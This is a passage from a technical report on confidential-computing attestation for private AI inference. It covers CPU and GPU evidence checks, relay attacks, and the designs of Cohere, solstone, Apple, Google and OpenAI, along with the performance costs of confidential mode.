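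Next, the virtual machine requests an attestation report from the AMD Secure Processor, a processor on the same chip that runs its own firmware. The request goes through an encrypted channel, so the hypervisor cannot alter it. The report contains the measurement of the software loaded at launch, the firmware versions, the security settings and the chip's identity. It also has 64 bytes for data the virtual machine supplies, such as the nonce. The Secure Processor signs the whole report. The customer's software verifies the signature because the operator could otherwise make up a report.

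The signature is useful only if the signing key belongs to a real AMD chip. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, which signs a key for each chip and firmware version. The customer's software follows this chain of certificates back to the root and compares the root with a copy it already has. If it downloaded the root each time, someone on the network could substitute a fake and forge everything below it. The software should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates, so that it rejects reports signed with a key that AMD no longer trusts, perhaps because someone stole it.

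A valid signature shows that the report came from genuine AMD hardware, but that hardware could be running old firmware with known flaws. The software therefore sets a minimum firmware version. The report lists both the version running and the version tied to the signing key, because a machine may keep using its old key for a while after an update. Asad and colleagues recommend applying the minimum to the version tied to the key.

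Checking that debug mode is off is just as important. A TDX machine in debug mode gives the hypervisor access to its private memory, according to *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia. If a customer ignored this setting, the operator could read their prompt even on a genuine machine running the right software.

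After this, the software compares the measurement with its reference value. Asad and colleagues describe how the Secure Processor builds the measurement one page of memory at a time:

new measurement = SHA-384(previous measurement, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each hash feeds into the next, so changing one byte or loading two pages in a different order changes the final value. If no one compares that value with the expected one, the operator could run a program that saves every prompt and still pass all the earlier checks.

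In a typical launch, the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the files needed for startup and the kernel's startup options. It doesn't cover programs the machine loads later from a disk or the network. One remedy is to put a hash of the whole disk into the startup options, so changing any file on the disk changes the measurement.

The GPU has its own keys and report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of Nvidia's design, a checker verifies them by following a chain of five certificates to Nvidia's root, asking an Nvidia service whether any has been revoked, and comparing the GPU's measurements with values that Nvidia has signed. A customer who skips this step won't know whether the GPU is running altered firmware or has its confidential mode off. With that mode off, the host's administrators can read the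 GPU's memory freely.

Finally, the customer's software checks that the encryption key belongs to the machine that produced the report. The virtual machine puts a hash of its public key in the report's 64-byte field, and the customer's software hashes the key it received and compares the two hashes. Without this check, the operator could take a genuine report from a properly protected machine and send it to the customer with its own key. All the other checks would pass, and the operator could decrypt the prompt.

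### Why the CPU and GPU evidence must be joined

The prompt reaches the GPU through the CPU, so a customer who checks only the GPU could be sending it through an ordinary virtual machine whose operator copies it on the way. Intel (2026) therefore warns that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. If the customer checks only the CPU, the protected virtual machine could still pass the prompt to an unprotected GPU.

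*C8s* (2026) describes a design for running groups of confidential machines in which the CPU is the starting point for trust and a combined report includes the GPU's evidence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection to the CPU only after the attestation checks succeed.

An operator could present valid reports from a protected CPU in one server and a protected GPU in another, then process the prompt somewhere else. Kostal and colleagues therefore want the checker to confirm that the CPU, the virtual machine and the GPUs are cryptographically tied together, and to release secrets only if all of them pass. Their format has a field for recording whether the parts are tied together, but it is optional and can be set to "unknown". A customer should therefore not assume that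 the CPU and GPU are tied together because each passed separately.

The draft also assumes that the hardware stays the same after the check. The check would not cover a GPU that the operator plugged in later, so the system has to block such changes. The draft further assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data directly with each other, which could be a problem for large models that run across several GPUs. The Blackwell study describes systems that encrypt the links between GPUs, but a provider using those links for confidential data would be outside the draft's assumptions.

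### Who appraises the evidence

The *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a standard from the IETF, which develops internet protocols, distinguishes the role of appraising the evidence from the role of relying on the result. One program can fill both roles, or two different organizations can each fill one. The standard names two common arrangements, the background check and the passport.

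*Remote Attestation*, a guide from the Canadian AI company Cohere, uses "background check" to mean that the customer's software sends the nonce, receives the raw evidence and appraises it. With a "passport", the provider's machine sends its evidence to an outside service, which appraises it and issues a signed result. The machine then shows this result to customers, whose software only has to verify the service's signature, the expiry time and a few other details.

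Intel runs such a service, Intel Trust Authority. It appraises the CPU evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, that service fetches the appropriate reference values, compares them with the evidence and returns a signed result. Intel adds Nvidia's result to its own. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

These services save customers the work of interpreting formats that differ between chips and keeping track of reference values and revoked certificates. But customers then have to trust the service to apply the rules honestly and keep its signing key safe. Intel's service also issues no combined result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. Intel offers a local program for checking GPU evidence, but the program still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

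Companies disagree about whether outside services make the check safer. Nvidia labels its cloud service "Most Secure" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Tinfoil, which sells private inference, refuses to use third-party attestation services because it thinks they make the security circular and defeat the purpose of verifying. This objection seems weaker for Nvidia's service than for an unrelated company's, since anyone checking an Nvidia GPU already relies on Nvidia's keys and reference values. But an online service is one more system an attacker could break into, and a customer who sees only its result might not notice if it is wrong.

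### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

Cohere launched Model Vault Encrypted on September 16, 2026. It runs models for each customer on dedicated machines, using confidential virtual machines on AMD or Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the encrypted version costs the same as the standard one.

The customer's applications send their requests to a proxy, a program that runs on the customer's own systems. The proxy can be a standalone program or a Python package. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists what it does before it sends anything:

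1. It fetches the deployment's public encryption key and the evidence or signed result.
2. It confirms that these are authentic.
3. It confirms that the hardware and software match an approved policy.
4. It confirms that the key belongs to the attested machine.
5. It confirms that the evidence or result is fresh.

Freshness is the last check here, but the order matters little as long as the proxy finishes every check before it encrypts the prompt. If any check fails, the proxy refuses the connection.

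On AMD machines, Cohere uses the background check. The proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the encryption key. It verifies the CPU evidence itself against AMD's certificates and uses Nvidia's service to verify the GPU evidence, so Nvidia is the only outside company that appraises evidence. The proxy downloads the reference values in signed policy files.

These AMD machines run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which adds another step to the verification. AMD's measurement covers a layer of Azure firmware that runs a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many computers. The virtual TPM records and signs measurements of the kernel, the startup options and other software. The AMD report confirms the virtual TPM's key, so the proxy can trace these measurements back to the hardware. If the firmware had a flaw, the virtual TPM might record the wrong measurements. Cohere's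 *Security Model* acknowledges that some low-level components from hardware vendors and cloud platforms are closed source. Attestation can identify their versions, but customers cannot inspect their code.

On Intel machines, Cohere uses the passport model. Intel Trust Authority sends the virtual machine a nonce, appraises its evidence, and issues a signed result that is valid for a few minutes. The proxy does not send its own nonce, but someone who copied the result could not use it to read prompts without the matching private key, which stays inside the TEE. The customer has to trust Intel's service as well as its hardware. Intel offers evidence that the service ran unmodified code inside TEEs. Intel also makes those TEEs, so this evidence helps more against a dishonest operator of the service than against a flaw in Intel's hardware.

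Cohere's AMD policy sets a minimum firmware version. On Intel machines, outdated firmware produces a warning but can still be acceptable. Cohere advises customers with sensitive workloads to review these warnings.

A customer could also undo much of the protection by using the product carelessly. Cohere's hosted proxy for demonstrations receives requests before they are encrypted for the TEE. According to Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API*, customers who use the proxy have to trust Cohere, and the company keeps it off by default. Relying on the green shield in Cohere's web app would also be a mistake, because the shield displays a deployment's attestation details but nothing ties that display to the customer's own connection.

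The local proxy is also Cohere's software, so a customer who always installs the latest version lets Cohere change the program that checks Cohere. The company recommends choosing a specific version for production use, which at least gives the customer time to examine an update.

### solstone's checks on the customer's device

solstone, a journal app from the company sol pbc, uses a small AI model to organize what people write. Customers whose computers cannot run the model can pay to use it on confidential hardware in Azure. jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe how the app checks that hardware before it sends any content or even the customer's login credential.

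On the customer's device, the app verifies the AMD report, a fresh statement from the virtual TPM, and the GPU's evidence. It also rejects firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing and does not fall back to another service.

The expected values are compiled into the open-source app, so the company can't make a customer's app accept different server software without publishing a new release. Cohere's AMD proxy instead downloads new policies, which are signed and publicly logged but take effect without the customer installing a new program.

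| | Cohere on AMD | Cohere on Intel | solstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appraises the CPU evidence | The customer's proxy | Intel's service | The customer's app |
| Who appraises the GPU evidence | Nvidia's service | Nvidia's service | The customer's app |
| How the checker knows the evidence is recent | It sends a nonce | The signed result expires within minutes | The virtual TPM signs a fresh statement |
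| Where the expected values are | In signed policies that the proxy downloads | In a policy registered with Intel | In the app itself |

Fixed reference values make urgent repairs slower. In November 2026, sol pbc deployed a new server image because the old one had two security flaws, one in the kernel and one in how the model server loaded media. The old image had to keep running while customers updated their apps, and even customers with the latest app could still be connected to it. A provider with central control of the reference values could have withdrawn the old image faster, but that control would also have let it approve a bad image more quickly.

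solstone's app fetches nothing from outside services during the check. This avoids depending on Intel's or Nvidia's servers, but the app also does not consult AMD's list of revoked certificates. The company plans to have its service supply a current copy of the list, which the app could verify from AMD's signature. Other gaps are that the app accepts three families of processor when the service uses only one, and that the minimum firmware version may not be AMD's newest.

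As of November 18, nobody outside the company had rebuilt the server image or audited the design. jer and extro disclose this, and they link the claims their design depends on to specific code or published records. The links make an outside review easier, but customers who cannot read the code still rely on the company's account.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

Checking that the key belongs to the attested machine is hard because of relay attacks, in which an attacker sits between the customer and a genuine TEE and uses the TEE's evidence to make the attacker's own connection look trustworthy. A nonce in the evidence shows that the evidence is new, but not who is at the other end of the connection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) distinguishes weak designs, which include only a nonce, from stronger ones that also include something specific to the connection, such as the server's certificate.

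Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden formally analyzed two published designs for combining attestation with TLS and found that neither tied the evidence to the secret keys of a particular connection (Sardar, 2025). One also failed to guarantee that the evidence was fresh. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Sardar and colleagues later tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection, and that none prevented relay attacks.

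*TEE Anchor* is more optimistic about the stronger designs. The disagreement seems to depend on whether an attacker could get the machine's private key. If the key never leaves the TEE, an attacker who relays the evidence cannot decrypt anything sent with that key. But if the key leaks, the attacker can impersonate the machine, and the key will still match its hash in the evidence. *TEE Anchor* assumes that a leak would require a physical attack.

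One response is to tie the evidence to values that exist only for a single connection. At the start of an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection, the server chooses a secret number y and sends the customer a public value, Y = g^y. The customer does the same with a secret x, and both sides can then calculate the shared secret g^xy. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes including this hash in the evidence:

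b = H(server role, group, Y)

Here H is a hash function and the group is the mathematical setting the two sides agreed on. The customer's software recalculates b from the Y it received. If an attacker had sent a different Y, the two hashes would not match. The method requires no changes to the provider's application, but the system has to make sure that Y came from a TLS connection inside the protected machine.

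The IETF draft *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026) opposes attesting while TLS is still setting up the connection, and lists 14 published security advisories about that approach, three of them critical. It argues that the evidence must also cover the shared secret. solstone's design appears to come closer to what the draft recommends. After the connection is set up, the server signs a second statement over a value that both sides derived from the live session, so a relay with two separate sessions would produce the wrong value.

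There is no settled standard yet. An IETF working group aims to tie evidence to each TLS connection without changing TLS, according to its IETF announcement. One proposal, the IETF's *Application Layer Attestation* (2026), would perform attestation after the connection is set up and support both passports and background checks.

Even a perfect tie between evidence and connection would not prevent a diversion attack, in which the customer's connection goes to another genuine TEE that runs the approved software but is in a building where the attacker can tamper with the hardware. The evidence correctly describes that machine but does not identify its owner or location. *TEE Anchor* argues that diversion is dangerous only if the attacker can physically attack the machine, and proposes adding proof of which organization it belongs to.

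solstone's evidence has no such proof yet. Tinfoil puts a hash of each machine's attestation report into the certificate for its web address, so an outsider running the same software cannot pose as one of Tinfoil's machines. This ties the machine to the company's domain, though not to a building.

### At start-up, per connection or per request

When Cohere launched its service, Kerner wrote that it was unclear whether verification happened once at start-up or on every request. Cohere's documentation describes a check for each session, which the proxy repeats whenever the encryption key changes. With the Python package, every response also includes an attestation certificate.

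A check at start-up can stop the wrong software from running. On AMD machines, the software's owner can sign the expected measurement in advance, and the processor will not complete the launch if the real measurement differs. But a customer who connects a week later needs to know that they have reached that machine and that the result still applies. Kostal and colleagues note that a combined result describes the machine's security only at the moment the verifier collected the evidence.

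Checking on each connection closes most of this gap, because a machine that has restarted with different software will fail the next check. However, the customer may be checking only the first machine. With Tinfoil's service, the customer's software verifies a router inside a TEE, and the router verifies the machines that run the models. The rules for the router's checks are part of its measured code. A bug in that code could send a prompt to an unsuitable machine even though the customer's own check had passed.

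The certificate sent with each response records the environment that served that request. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that customers can use it to verify past requests, which could help an auditor. The certificate arrives after the prompt has been sent, so it cannot protect that prompt.

More frequent checks also do little against an attacker who breaks into approved software while it is running. Asad and colleagues stress that AMD's measurement covers what the machine loaded at launch. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw an hour later may leave that measurement unchanged, so a check on every request would keep passing. solstone's promise to keep nothing that customers send has the same weakness, because it depends on the server software doing what its published code is meant to do.

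## How mature confidential computing on GPUs is

A customer who checks a GPU's attestation, as Cohere's proxy does, learns that the GPU is genuine and that its confidential mode is on. How much this helps depends on what the mode protects and whether it is practical for providers to run their best models with it on.

### What Nvidia's confidential mode protects

The protection begins when the GPU starts up. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), an Nvidia white paper, explains that the GPU loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset. This stops a cloud operator from installing firmware that copies prompts, although customers still have to trust that Nvidia's own firmware has no serious flaws.

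Next, the driver in the confidential virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory, so they exchange data through bounce buffers in ordinary memory. The operator can read these buffers, but they hold only encrypted data. The virtual machine encrypts the prompt and places it in a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies and decrypts it. The response returns the same way. The encryption adds a tag to each message to expose any tampering, and both sides count the messages so that the operator can't record one and resend it later.

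Inside the GPU, the prompt sits in a protected region of memory. Hardware firewalls keep out the host's operating system and the cloud's administrators, according to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025). The GPU does not encrypt data in this region (Yin and Wang, *The Serialized Bridge*, 2026). The firewalls therefore stop other software from reading a prompt, but they would not stop someone who managed to read the memory chips directly.

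Most servers contain a small management processor that lets technicians control the machine remotely. In confidential mode, the GPU gives this processor only basic health information and disables its own performance counters. A separate mode for developers keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, so customers should check that the GPU handling their data is not in that mode.

### What Nvidia excludes and whom it makes responsible

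Nvidia's documents differ on physical attacks. According to the white paper, the design is meant to protect against basic ones, such as using a device to read the traffic between the CPU and its memory, but not sophisticated ones. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes all physical attacks, as well as side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. Customers should probably plan around the *Trust & Threat Model*, since the TEE.fail attack used a device that reads memory traffic to attack servers. Both documents exclude denial of service, because the operator can switch the machine off.

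For someone who distrusts the provider, the most important threats that Nvidia excludes involve software. Nvidia does not claim to protect against a malicious virtual machine image supplied by the model's owner, flaws in the program that runs the model, or an application that logs its users' prompts. Confidential computing mode also does not help if an attacker gains control of the administrator who handles attestation or releases keys.

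These gaps make more sense given the situation Nvidia has in mind, in which a model company wants to run its model on machines that it does not control, for a business that does not want to share its data. Nvidia divides the responsibilities among several parties:

| Party | What Nvidia relies on it to do | What the design keeps from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved software and protect the model | The business's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
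| Business that owns the data | Decide which data goes in and what anyone may log or keep | Readable weights and the keys to them |
| Operator of the machines | Keep them available and start them correctly | Weights, keys and decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Implement attestation correctly and issue patches | The model's keys, unless it runs the key service |
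| Application developer | Handle prompts and logging as the business requires | Weights and keys |
| Key-release authority | Give keys only to machines that pass attestation | Administrative control of the machines, by default |

On a hosted service, one company may own the model, write the application and release the keys. The separation shown in the table then largely disappears, and the customer depends on what the provider has put in the virtual machine image. Nvidia's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* places that image under the model provider's control. Nvidia suggests that code handling customers' data may still need source code reviews, outside audits or reproducible builds (which produce the same binary from the same source code).

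### From one GPU to a rack of 72

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. At first, each confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU, and the largest models are too large for one. Nvidia then added Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches connecting them to a single virtual machine.

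Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between them. According to Nvidia's announcement of the mode, the company removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The design is safe from other customers because nobody else can use those GPUs at the same time, but it is weaker against someone with physical access to the links. It also wastes capacity when a customer needs only two or three GPUs.

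The Blackwell generation removed this compromise. Its B200 and B300 servers encrypt NVLink traffic and can protect up to eight GPUs together. The operator can divide a B300 server into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs for different customers. The RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper Blackwell card without NVLink, also supports the confidential mode.

Yin and Wang tested these groups of GPUs on a B300 server. Two GPUs in one confidential virtual machine exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, and two customers could run side by side while each saw only its own GPUs. A software bug prevented them from testing calculations across all eight GPUs.

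Yin and Wang also found a gap in the attestation. The operator runs a program called Fabric Manager, which sets up the switches and decides where traffic between GPUs can go. A customer can verify the CPU, the GPUs and the apparent health of the connections, but not Fabric Manager or the routes it has programmed. Running a model across several B300 GPUs therefore requires trusting the operator to configure these routes correctly, unlike running it on a single GPU. Yin and Wang want providers to disclose this dependence.

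In principle, Blackwell GPUs can also work without bounce buffers. With a protocol called TDISP, the GPU joins the virtual machine's TEE and exchanges data with it directly over an encrypted link. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support TDISP. Nvidia's 2025 white paper described this as a future option, and in May 2026 Yin and Wang reported that it had not yet reached mainstream software.

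Nvidia announced its next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in January 2026. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, which would make confidential computing possible for much larger models. Nvidia claims "near-native performance" in *Confidential AI Solutions*, but the independent tests below cover only Hopper and Blackwell.

The biggest change across GPU generations is in how the links between GPUs are protected. Memory protection has changed less, since Blackwell still relies on a firewall and does not encrypt data inside the GPU.

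### How much the mode slows models down

Nvidia reports that Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode reach up to 98% of their normal performance when running models. The words "up to" are important. Yin and Wang measured very different costs on a single B300 GPU with an Intel TDX virtual machine, depending on the model and the task:

| Model and task | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
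| GPT-OSS-120B, light online traffic | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, heavy traffic | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, heavy traffic | 2,357 tokens/s | 2,022 tokens/s | −14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, heavy traffic | 5,282 tokens/s | 3,981 tokens/s | −24.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, heavy traffic | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, wait for the first token when reloading cached prompts | 405 ms | 935 ms | +131% |

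The two models that lost about a quarter of their speed are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They make more small transfers between the CPU and the GPU at each step.

Those transfers cause nearly all the slowdown. The GPU multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode, but each transfer took roughly 330 microseconds to set up, however little data it carried. When Yin and Wang profiled Qwen3.6-27B, 1,138 small transfers accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that confidential mode added.

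A provider can avoid much of this slowdown. Yin and Wang tested vLLM, a popular program for serving models, which normally saves time by overlapping data transfers with other work. In confidential mode the transfers have to go one at a time, so trying to overlap them adds delay. Turning off the overlap setting raised the speed of Qwen3.6-27B from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Yin and Wang put the remaining slowdown at about 1%, because ordinary mode reached 4,153 tokens per second with the same setting off. That estimate understates the slowdown, since a provider using ordinary mode would leave the setting on and get 4,522.

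*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by two researchers at Confidential.ai, found a similar pattern on the B200. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its throughput, but standard serving software lost 30–40%. Nvidia's figure therefore seems achievable, but only with careful setup.

Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential hosting and so has little reason to exaggerate the overhead. But most of their results come from single runs, so the results are better evidence of large effects than of differences of a few percent.

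Older and slower GPUs lose less, because the fixed overhead of each transfer is a smaller share of the total time. With the same software and workload, the RTX PRO 6000 lost about 10% and the B300 about 26%. On an H200, Qwen3.6-27B fell from 3,497 to 3,106 tokens per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites two earlier studies of Hopper GPUs. One also found that transfers between the CPU and GPU were an important source of overhead, and the other found that switching between models took longer in confidential mode.

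Slow model loading could be a serious problem for a provider that switches its GPUs between models as demand changes. Loading GPT-OSS-120B onto a B300 in confidential mode took 287 seconds with vLLM's standard method. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several secure channels in advance and loading parts of the model in parallel.

A provider that loses a quarter of its capacity in confidential mode has a financial incentive to leave the mode off, so an auditor has reason to check a promise to use it.

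### Accelerators with and without their own TEE

A GPU is one kind of accelerator, a chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. In a 2025 paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect data on an accelerator. Either the accelerator has its own TEE, or the provider attaches it to a TEE on the CPU.

An accelerator with its own trusted execution environment (TEE) could hold the only key that decrypts the prompt. The CPU would pass along encrypted data, so the customer would have to trust only the accelerator's hardware, firmware and attestation, and nothing on the CPU.

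Nvidia's GPUs have their own TEE but receive the prompt through a TEE on the CPU, so the customer also has to trust Intel or AMD, the virtual machine's operating system, the GPU driver and the serving software. But the CPU's TEE also gives the provider a protected place for work that GPUs do not usually handle, such as managing requests from many users.

If the accelerator has no TEE, the provider can connect it to a TEE on the CPU. Features of the CPU or the hypervisor then ensure that only the TEE can use the accelerator, for example by reserving certain processor cores for that purpose. The provider can also treat an entire virtual machine, including its accelerator, as the TEE, but then the operating system must also be trusted.

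Bridging would let providers use chips that have no confidential mode, but the protection is weaker. Data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach is "not airtight" and may be open to side-channel attacks. The customer has to trust the physical security of the connection and the mechanism that reserves the accelerator. The accelerator must also isolate its memory and disable its debugging features. Without built-in attestation, it may have no way to prove to a remote customer that it has done so.

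The paper treats the accelerator as a single device and does not cover connections between accelerators. A provider using either approach for a model that needs many chips would have to secure those connections separately.

Providers have their own reason to adopt these designs, because a TEE can also protect a model's weights from the cloud company that hosts it. Red Hat, which is working on such a system with the Tinfoil community, says the model's owner checks the machine before releasing the key to the weights, and the customer checks it before sending data. A provider that wants only to protect its weights could do the first check without offering customers the second.

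### What OpenAI and Anthropic have deployed

OpenAI announced a set of privacy features called OpenAI Private Intelligence on September 29, 2026. One part combines zero data retention (ZDR) with Private Safety Processing, the automated monitoring system that OpenAI had previewed in August. The other, Private Inference, uses confidential computing. On November 25, chief executive Sam Altman announced that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

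OpenAI says its private inference service keeps prompts and responses encrypted during processing, inside isolated hardware that customers can verify. If this works as described, OpenAI's engineers should be unable to read the prompts or responses. The company's product page labels the service an alpha and gives no price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026).

Outsiders cannot yet judge the design. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how the service works technically, which customers are testing it or when it will launch. A customer considering it would want to know which hardware it uses, who checks the attestation evidence and whether outsiders can inspect the attested software.

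Customers should also ask where the safety monitoring runs. A scanner has to read a prompt to judge whether it is dangerous. If OpenAI ran the scanner outside the TEE, the prompt would have to leave the TEE in readable form, even if no employee looked at it. If the scanner ran inside, customers would need to know what information it sends out.

OpenAI seems to intend private inference for more than a few businesses. One of its job advertisements describes a team building it for ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices, with the aim of keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI".

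Anthropic has published less about an actual service. Its paper with Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is a reference design that Irregular describes as the product of a research collaboration. The paper does not describe a system that Anthropic's customers can use, and there is no public sign that Anthropic has launched one since.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's system for keeping monitoring data in customers' own cloud storage, limits who can read the data after Anthropic has processed a request. It does not run the model in a TEE or hide the prompt from Anthropic's servers while the model is running.

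Other companies have gone further than OpenAI's small test. The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as already running private inference systems. Smaller companies such as Cohere and Tinfoil sell private inference. But OpenAI's test is the clearest sign so far of a leading independent lab offering it for its most capable models.

Capacity is one obstacle to expanding that test. Shekar, the OpenAI employee leading the effort, wrote that the company was acquiring confidential computing capacity so that it could scale up, but he gave no figures. A provider can turn on the mode only on servers that have a GPU that supports it, an Intel or AMD processor with the right features, and compatible firmware and drivers.

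Cloud companies are still adding machines that support confidential computing on GPUs. Google Cloud already had confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, and has offered a version with RTX PRO 6000s as a preview. Those machines can run smaller models, but the largest models require many GPUs with protected links between them, which Nvidia has offered only since its Blackwell generation.

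## Matching attested software to reviewed source code

The measurement in an attestation is a number that doesn't show what a program does, since even a program that copies every prompt has one. To find out, somebody has to match the number to source code and read that code.

### From source code to a refusal

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how source code, published fingerprints, public logs and attestation fit together. A complete chain works like this:

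1. The provider publishes its source code, and reviewers look for anything that stores or leaks prompts.
2. Reviewers compile the source themselves. If the build is reproducible, they get exactly the binary that the provider runs. Without this step, a provider could publish clean code and run something else.
3. They calculate the measurement that the binary should produce, which becomes the reference value.
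4. The provider enters that value in a transparency log, a public record that it can add to but cannot quietly rewrite. Without a log, a provider could approve a bad version for one afternoon and leave no trace.
5. The customer's software refuses to send a prompt to any machine whose measurement is not in the log.

The third step can be fairly easy. For example, dstack is an open-source system for running ordinary applications inside confidential virtual machines. It uses Intel's TDX, which keeps measurements in several registers. These measurements cover the firmware, the kernel, the startup options and a file listing the application's containers (packaged programs). According to zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), a free tool can recalculate the expected values on a computer without TDX.

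Few services have the whole chain from reviewed source code to attested software. solstone's server image comes from a public build recipe that fixes every input by its hash, and the app refuses other images. But jer and extro write that the company controls every key that signs its public records, and that a log outside its control is still only planned.

A log also cannot stop a provider from releasing bad software. It only gives outsiders a chance to notice, so it is of little use unless someone checks it.

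### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for the user's own device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out special access that would let Apple staff bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. It also rules out any way to widen staff access by loading more software onto a running server.

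Apple also promised to publish the software images of every production build and list them in a transparency log. It further promised that users' devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). Before using a build that copied prompts, Apple would therefore have to publish it where researchers could find it.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes how researchers can examine these releases on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. They can check the log's consistency, download the binaries for a release, start it in a virtual machine and send it requests. They can also modify and debug the software. The virtual machine uses demonstration models and an adapted kernel and startup process, so it is suited to studying the software but not the hardware.

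Apple has released the source code of only some components, under a limited-use license, including the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the transparency log, and the filter for logs that leave a server. These choices are sensible because a mistake in any of these components could undo the privacy guarantees. For everything else, researchers have to study compiled binaries.

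Outsiders can't rebuild the whole system from source. Researchers can read the binaries instead, which is slower than reading source code, but they don't have to check that the binaries match the source because they are examining the program that runs.

Apple pays people to find security flaws, offering up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges, $250,000 for one that obtains a user's request data outside the protected area, and $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network. Users still rely on Apple for the software on their device that performs the check.

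### PCC on Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would run PCC outside its own data centers for the first time (InfoQ, *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, 2026). The new servers combine Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. PCC also continues to run on Apple's own chips.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists several additions to an ordinary confidential-computing setup. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all Google hardware in the fleet, which should make it harder to pass off another genuine machine as part of PCC. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one stolen vendor key should not be enough to forge it.

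Apple also includes the host's firmware and operating system in the software it must open to inspection. Most designs treat the host as hostile and try to make it irrelevant to security. Apple does not want to rely on that alone, partly because of side-channel attacks. Google runs the machines, but Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

Apple said in June that the Google servers would move gradually toward the full set of protections during a summer preview. It also promised to publish all the binaries, provide research tools, give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and update its Security Guide later in the year. An auditor looking at a request from that summer should ask which protections were active when it was sent.

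PCC has also become more complicated. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a new table of contents for the Security Guide. It lists agents that call tools, an agent that keeps "bounded cross-request state" during a conversation, and settings that Apple can change while a server is running. Some servers now check other servers on behalf of the user's device. The documentation shows researchers where to look, but each feature adds another place where a prompt could be retained or a setting could affect how prompts are handled.

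### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for phone features, using AMD confidential virtual machines and Google's AI chips (TPUs). Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that Google publishes a hash of each server application in a ledger before the application handles traffic.

Each hash commits Google to a particular binary. If Google later gave an auditor a different one, its hash would not match. But Google did not publish the binaries themselves at launch, so outsiders could tell that the software had changed but not what it did. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the code in later releases.

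The phone checks that the server can use a particular key, which Google's internal systems allow only after verifying the server's attestation. This resembles the passport arrangement, except that the provider verifies its own server. The phone does not check the server's hardware evidence against a public log.

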